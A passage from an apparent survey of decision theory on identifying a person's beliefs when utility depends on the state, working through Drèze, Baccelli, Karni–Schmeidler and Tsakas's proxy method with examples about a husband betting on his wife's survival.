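Karni uses these plans to find bets that exactly offset the differences between effects. Someone who holds such a bet does not care which effect occurs, so they choose the least unpleasant action regardless of any news. If such a bet paid Mr. Smith $100,000 on his wife's death and nothing on her survival, he would choose the least tiring level of care whatever the doctors told him. An observer can therefore test whether equal payments have equal utility in every state.

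Inferring beliefs this way requires strong assumptions. The person must carry out the plan when the news arrives, and the disutility of an action must be additive with the utility of the outcome. There must also be enough bets that fully compensate for differences between effects, and Karni notes that there may be none. If no sum could compensate Mr. Smith for losing his wife, the theory does not apply to him, and Drèze's method fails for the same reason.

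### When influence is not enough

In *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility*, Baccelli (2019) argues that a person's influence over an event is not always enough to reveal their beliefs. He considers people who maximize expected utility and whose ways of influencing events are hidden and do not in themselves reduce their utility. His counterexample needs three states, which in Mr. Smith's case could be that his wife recovers fully, survives with a disability, or dies.

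Suppose his care affects whether she survives, but he always thinks the two kinds of survival equally likely. If each has probability r, and a bet pays f₁, f₂ and f₃ in the three states, its expected utility is

r × u(f₁) + (1 − 2r) × u(f₂) + r × u(f₃)

= (r/2) × 2u(f₁) + (1 − 2r) × u(f₂) + (3r/2) × (2/3)u(f₃).

The second line describes a man who thinks disability is three times as likely as full recovery, and who values money three times as much after a full recovery as after a disability. The two lines are equal at every level of care, so both men make the same bets. When r is 0.3, the first man assigns recovery, death and disability probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, while the second assigns them 0.15, 0.4 and 0.45. An observer can infer the 40 percent chance of death, but not how the remaining 60 percent divides between recovery and disability.

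Drèze and Rustichini had written that the method identifies a person's beliefs if and only if the person believes they can influence the probability of every state. The method fails here even though Mr. Smith can influence all three. Drèze had correctly stated in 1987 that Π must contain as many linearly independent probability functions as there are states; that is, none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Mr. Smith would also need some way to change the balance between recovery and disability, perhaps by helping his wife with her exercises. Drèze and Rustichini accept that identification is only partial when the condition fails.

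Baccelli also objects that, even when the condition holds, the method yields a set of probabilities, each tied to something Mr. Smith might do, whereas the observer wanted to know how likely Mr. Smith thinks his wife is to live. Baccelli concludes that the method replaces one identification problem with another, because nobody has shown how to extract from the set a single belief that is independent of the person's own actions.

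This objection seems too severe in Mr. Smith's case. If nobody has offered him a bet, he will take good care of his wife, so 0.6 is a sensible answer when she asks about her chances. The objection is stronger if she wants to know her chances under someone else's care, because the 0.6 reflects his confidence in his own nursing as well as his view of her illness.

The bets also cannot show that he has any influence. Someone with no influence would bet the same way if he were unsure whether her chance of survival was 0.4 or 0.6 and optimistically judged each bet by the more favourable figure. Baccelli shows that choices among bets cannot distinguish such optimism from the simplest form of moral hazard.

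### Identifying beliefs without influence

In *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, Baccelli argues that influence is not necessary either. The calculation for Mr. Smith works because he uses different probabilities for different bets, whatever his reason. People who depart from expected utility can also do this without any influence over the event. In *maxmin expected utility*, for example, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989, a person who is unsure of the probabilities judges each act by whichever probabilities in a set are least favourable to it.

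Suppose Mr. Smith has no influence and judges bets in this way, with probabilities ranging from 0.4 to 0.6. He uses 0.4 for small bets on her death and 0.6 for very large ones, because her death is the worse outcome for him when the bet is small. The marginal values are 0.4 and 0.3 before the switch and 0.6 and 0.2 after it. The same algebra recovers both probabilities and the factor of 1/2.

Baccelli's theorem covers people whose choices fit a single utility function for all states and a finite set of probability functions, each of which gives every state a positive probability. If the set contains as many linearly independent functions as there are states, no description with state-dependent utility fits the same choices. He assumes that a state affects utility in the same way for every act. Otherwise an analyst could adjust the probabilities and utilities separately for each act, and the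 original problem would return. Drèze's method also needs this assumption, though he did not state it.

The theorem does not help with people who follow Savage's theory and cannot affect the event. They use the same probabilities for every bet, so the observer never sees them switch from one set of probabilities to another. For people who depart from expected utility, the recovered probabilities may not measure belief alone. A man who judges each bet by the least favorable probability between 0.4 and 0.6 may be very unsure of his wife's chances, or he may just be cautious.

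## Can hypothetical choices or bets on related events reveal beliefs?

Suppose Mr. Smith follows Savage's theory and cannot affect his wife's operation. An observer cannot learn his beliefs from his bets on her survival alone. The observer could also ask what he would prefer if her chance of survival were some stated number, although nobody can set that chance. Or the observer could have him bet on a related event that doesn't affect how much he values money once he knows whether she survived.

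### Preferences under stated chances

Karni and Schmeidler (1980) ask the person for two rankings in *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, a working paper that wasn't published in a journal until 2016.

The first is a ranking of acts, each of which gives a lottery with known odds in every state. The available prizes may differ between states, so nobody has to imagine a six-egg omelet made with a rotten egg. The second is a ranking of *prize-state lotteries*, which assign stated probabilities to pairs of a prize and a state. One such lottery gives a 30 percent chance that Mrs. Smith lives and her husband has $100, and a 70 percent chance that she dies and he has nothing. The husband must rank these lotteries as if the stated chances were true, whatever he believes.

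Karni and Schmeidler assume that both rankings satisfy the usual axioms of expected utility for lotteries. The ranking of acts then yields a number w(x, s) for each prize x in each state s that combines probability and utility. The ranking of prize-state lotteries yields a pure utility u(x, s), because each lottery specifies its probabilities. It also puts the utilities for all states on one scale, since a single lottery can combine several states.

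A consistency axiom connects the rankings. Take two prize-state lotteries that give every state some chance and differ only in what Mr. Smith receives if his wife dies. He must rank them as he ranks the two acts that offer the same prizes at the same odds within each state. His taste for money after her death, in other words, does not depend on how likely her death is. It follows that within each state w is just u multiplied by some number c(s), apart from a constant that has no effect on choices among acts. That number can only reflect how likely he thinks the state is, so

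p(s) = c(s) ÷ (the sum of c over all states).

The downhearted husband enjoys money half as much if his wife dies. Suppose he also values her survival for itself, which adds 1,000 to his utility if she lives.

1. In real bets, he is indifferent between $50 if she lives and $100 if she dies. A dollar therefore carries twice as much weight in the first state, and the ratio of the weights is 2:1.
2. Told to suppose that her chance is exactly even, he is again indifferent between those two payments. The stated chances are equal, so the ratio of the utilities of a dollar must be 2:1.
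3. Dividing the weights by the utilities leaves probabilities in the ratio 1:1. He thinks she has an even chance.

His choices between lotteries with different stated chances of her survival also show what her survival is worth to him. He is indifferent between a 50 percent chance that she survives, with $100 if she dies, and a 52.5 percent chance that she survives, with no money either way, because both have an expected utility of 525.

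The method also works for the cautious and ascetic husbands, since Karni and Schmeidler place no restriction on how a person's tastes in one state relate to those in another. It can't reveal the devastated husband's belief unless the prizes include something he would still want after his wife's death. Karni and Schmeidler assign a state zero probability only if the person doesn't care what acts pay there but does care about the prizes there in the hypothetical lotteries. The devastated husband doesn't care what he gets in the state where his wife dies in either ranking, so they would not conclude that he is certain she will live.

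### Other hypothetical comparisons

In *On State-Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, Karni, Schmeidler and Karl Vind (1983) use less hypothetical data. They fix one set of stated chances for the states and consider only lotteries with those chances. Karni, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2022) acknowledge in *David Schmeidler's contributions to decision theory* that the inferred beliefs depend on which chances the analyst fixes.

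Suppose Mr. Smith's answers imply a utility ratio of 2:1 when the stated chance of survival is 50 percent, but 3:1 when it is 90 percent, perhaps because an unexpected death would upset him more. His real bets give weights of 2:1. An analyst would infer that he gives his wife a 50 percent chance of survival from the first set of answers, but 40 percent from the second. The 1983 axioms allow this discrepancy because they cover only one stated chance at a time. Karni and Schmeidler rule it out by requiring a single ranking of all prize-state lotteries, which makes the utilities the same at every stated chance.

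In 1973 Fishburn proposed comparing acts conditional on different events. Mr. Smith, for example, would compare receiving $100 supposing that his wife lives with receiving $1,000 supposing that she dies. Fishburn's theorem requires that, for any two mutually exclusive events, the person does not prefer every consequence under one to every consequence under the other. Karni and Schmeidler object that this requirement excludes problems such as life insurance. It would also exclude Mr. Smith's case if he would rather have his wife alive than receive any sum on offer.

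As Tsakas describes it, the theorem of Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1990) relies on comparing lotteries in different states. For example, Mr. Smith might compare a coin toss for $100 in the state where his wife lives with a sure $60 in the state where she dies. He doesn't need to be told her chance of survival, because each option specifies whether she lives. Karni and Schmeidler's ranking includes such comparisons as extreme cases, in which each lottery puts all its probability on one state.

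### Can statements replace choices?

Karni and Schmeidler defend their hypothetical lotteries with the example of a football fan who can watch a match in an open stadium or on television. He can easily say in advance what he would do if the forecast gave a 15 percent chance of rain. It is stranger to ask whether he would rather be in the stadium in the rain or at home in sunshine. They admit that it is "hard to imagine an actual situation involving this kind of choice", but find the comparison conceivable. They argue that people do sometimes choose between different chances of the same event, as when a traveller cancels a flight in bad weather and goes by land. They add that critics had made the same complaint about Savage's constant acts.

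Unlike the traveller, Mr. Smith cannot affect the risk. No experimenter can set his wife's chance of survival at 30 percent, so the second ranking has to consist of what he says he would prefer. Economists distrust such statements because the speaker loses nothing by answering carelessly or dishonestly.

The consistency axiom is only a partial safeguard because it applies to lotteries that differ in a single state. Suppose the downhearted husband falsely says that a dollar is worth three times as much to him with his wife as without her. He can still satisfy the axiom, and an observer would infer that he gives her a 40 percent chance of surviving instead of 50. The observer can't use his real bets to check his comparison between states, and the inferred belief depends on that comparison.

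If we have to trust what he says, we could just ask him for the probability. Karni and Schmeidler's method still has an advantage if he is more candid about money than about his wife's prospects. A surgeon who wants to comfort his wife may exaggerate her chances but have no reason to misstate how he would feel about $100 as a widower.

Baccelli uses Karni and Schmeidler's theorem to argue that any complete solution must rely on preferences that go beyond choices. He takes this to show a limit of the revealed preference approach, the official doctrine in economics that preferences should be inferred from choices. He seems right about bets on the original event, because a complete solution must also cover people who follow Savage's theory and cannot affect the event. Hypothetical answers are unreliable, but that does not make the real bets any more informative.

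### Betting on a drug trial

Tsakas (2025), in *Belief identification by proxy*, uses real bets but adds a second event to bet on. His example is again the wife of the paralysed man, who values money more if her husband recovers. The husband enters a trial and receives either a drug or a placebo, with probability 1/2 each. His treatment is the *proxy*, and his wife knows the odds but not which one he received.

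She bets on the treatment separately for each outcome, and each bet counts only if that outcome occurs. With invented numbers, suppose she is risk-neutral and holds a bet that pays $100 if he recovers and had the placebo. The least she would exchange it for is $25, payable if he recovers, whichever treatment he had. So her probability that he had the placebo, given that he recovers, is 0.25. Her greater enjoyment of money after his recovery does not affect this figure, because it raises the value of the bet and of the $25 in the same proportion. For the bet that counts only if he stays paralysed, the corresponding sum is $56.25, which gives a probability of 0.5625.

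These two probabilities must average out to the known 1/2. If r is her overall probability that he recovers,

0.25r + 0.5625(1 − r) = 0.5,

so r = 0.0625/0.3125 = 0.2. We can now fill in all her probabilities.

| | Drug | Placebo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| He recovers | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| He stays paralysed | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Total | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The 0.2 includes her hope that he received a useful drug. The observer wants the belief she would have had without the trial, which is her probability of recovery given the placebo, 0.05/0.5 = 0.1.

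Tsakas's numbers for the trial are different but also give 10 percent. In his example, the same woman is indifferent about buying an insurance policy that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if her husband stays paralysed. An analyst who assumed that money was equally valuable to her either way would conclude that she gave him a 90 percent chance of recovery. The quadratic scoring rule, a common method that pays people a fixed sum minus a penalty for inaccuracy, would also lead her to report 90 percent. Once the proxy has shown that her belief is 10 percent, her indifference about the policy implies that a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers than if he stays paralysed.

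### What the wife must not care about

The method assumes that, for a given state of her husband's health, money is worth the same to her whichever treatment he had. She may still have feelings about the treatment, as long as they do not change what an extra dollar is worth to her. Suppose the drug had side effects that were expensive to treat, so that money was worth twice as much to her after a recovery with the drug as after one with the placebo. She would then exchange the first bet for about $14 instead of $25, and the observer would put her belief at about 4 percent instead of 10.

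Tsakas's method requires three further conditions. The wife must accept the announced odds of the trial. At least one result of the proxy (here, the placebo) must leave her original belief unchanged. The proxy must also be related to the outcome; otherwise both of her conditional probabilities would be 1/2 and any value of r would fit. With more than two outcomes, her conditional probabilities must be linearly independent, much as in Drèze's method, so the proxy needs at least as many results as there are outcomes.

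Choices can test whether the proxy is related to the outcome, but only if we already grant that she has no stake in the proxy. They cannot test the other conditions. Tsakas compares his method to the use of instrumental variables in econometrics, where researchers replace a doubtful assumption with one that is easier to defend. It is easier to believe that the wife does not care which pill her husband took, given his health, than that she would enjoy money equally whether or not he recovered. But her choices cannot confirm this assumption about her tastes. Baccelli's conclusion therefore holds in a weaker form, since the data can consist entirely of choices but interpreting them still requires assumptions that choices cannot test.

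When the proxy is only weakly related to the outcome, small rounding errors can also distort the inferred belief. Suppose the wife thinks the drug would raise her husband's chance of recovery only from 10 to 12 percent. Her exact probability that he received the placebo is then about 0.455 if he recovers and 0.506 if he does not. If she rounds these to 0.45 and 0.51, the observer will calculate her original belief as 15 percent rather than 10.

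### Finding a suitable proxy

Tsakas supposes that the husband does not know he is in a trial, so that the placebo leaves the wife's belief unchanged. The usual rules on consent would forbid such a trial. As an alternative, Tsakas uses a gene that half of all men carry and that affects recovery but nothing else. The wife bets on whether her husband has the gene. Her original belief is then her overall probability that he recovers, because nobody has intervened in his treatment. Unlike Drèze's method, this one can also reveal beliefs about facts that are already settled.

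An experimenter may not be able to find such a gene or trial. Tsakas argues that the experimenter can nearly always construct a proxy instead. The experimenter asks several experts whether the husband will recover and puts a green ball in an urn for each yes and a red ball for each no. The experimenter then adds meaningless balls, half of them green and half red, and draws one ball at random. The wife learns its colour and what share of the balls of that colour represent real predictions. She then bets on whether the drawn ball represents a real prediction.

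This construction does not seem to work as described. Suppose the ball is green and she learns that six of the ten green balls represent real predictions. His health may be related to how many experts said yes, but it is unrelated to which of those ten balls was drawn. She should therefore give a probability of 0.6 whether he recovers or not, so we cannot infer her belief from these answers. The trial and the gene avoid this problem because she expects recovery to be more common in one group than in the other.

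### Practical methods and tests

Tsakas (2021, *Identification of misreported beliefs*) proposes a simpler test that shows only whether a reported belief is too high or too low. Suppose a voter thinks her party has an even chance of winning an election, and a $100 prize has a utility of 100 to her if the party wins and 50 if it loses. A standard scoring rule that rewards her with chances of winning the prize would lead her to report a probability of 2/3. The experimenter can make a donation that would raise the party's chance, say to 60 percent. The voter chooses between two coin tosses. One yields either both the prize and the donation or neither, and the other yields either the prize alone or the donation alone.

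The prize is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 50 = 75 to her without the donation and 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 50 = 80 with it, so she prefers the toss that pairs the prize with the donation. This shows that her report was too high. Her desire for the party to win does not affect the comparison, because both tosses give the same chance of a donation. The experimenter needs to know only that the donation helps, not how much.

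Two earlier papers proposed ways to elicit the belief itself. Karni's *Elicitation of Subjective Probabilities When Preferences Are State-Dependent* (1999) and the first of two methods by Jean-Yves Jaffray and Karni (1999) assume that utility is bounded in every state. Their estimates approach the person's true probabilities only as the payments grow without limit, so an experimenter must spend enormous sums or ask about imaginary ones, as the authors recognized. Jaffray and Karni's second method is for people with hidden financial stakes, such as an analyst who already owns the stock she is forecasting. It measures those stakes and corrects for them, but it does not work for a husband who cares about his wife's survival for its own sake.

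Jay Lu (2019) showed how to identify beliefs from many choices that people make after receiving independent pieces of information, as loan officers and doctors do. Tsakas points out that this method doesn't help with a single event, such as one patient's recovery.

Nobody appears to have published an experimental test of the proxy method. The closest experimental work deals with a different distortion. *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters* (Benoît, Dubra and Romagnoli, 2020) develops and uses a method for people who like betting on their own abilities. Experimenters testing Tsakas's method would have to find out whether people can answer its questions. The wife, for example, must suppose that her husband has recovered and then reason backwards to the treatment he probably had. Tsakas lists such conditional reasoning among the practical difficulties, along with errors in updating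 beliefs and the complexity of the payment rules. In his 2022 version he suggested measuring people's updating errors separately and correcting for them.

Other recent work addresses related problems. *Identifying Belief-dependent Preferences* (2025) concerns people whose beliefs affect their well-being, such as a husband who takes comfort in hope. It identifies their beliefs from choices among menus of acts that will become available later. *Risk aversion with two risks for state-dependent utilities* (2026) takes the probabilities as given and gives conditions under which a person who dislikes one risk still dislikes it when another is present.
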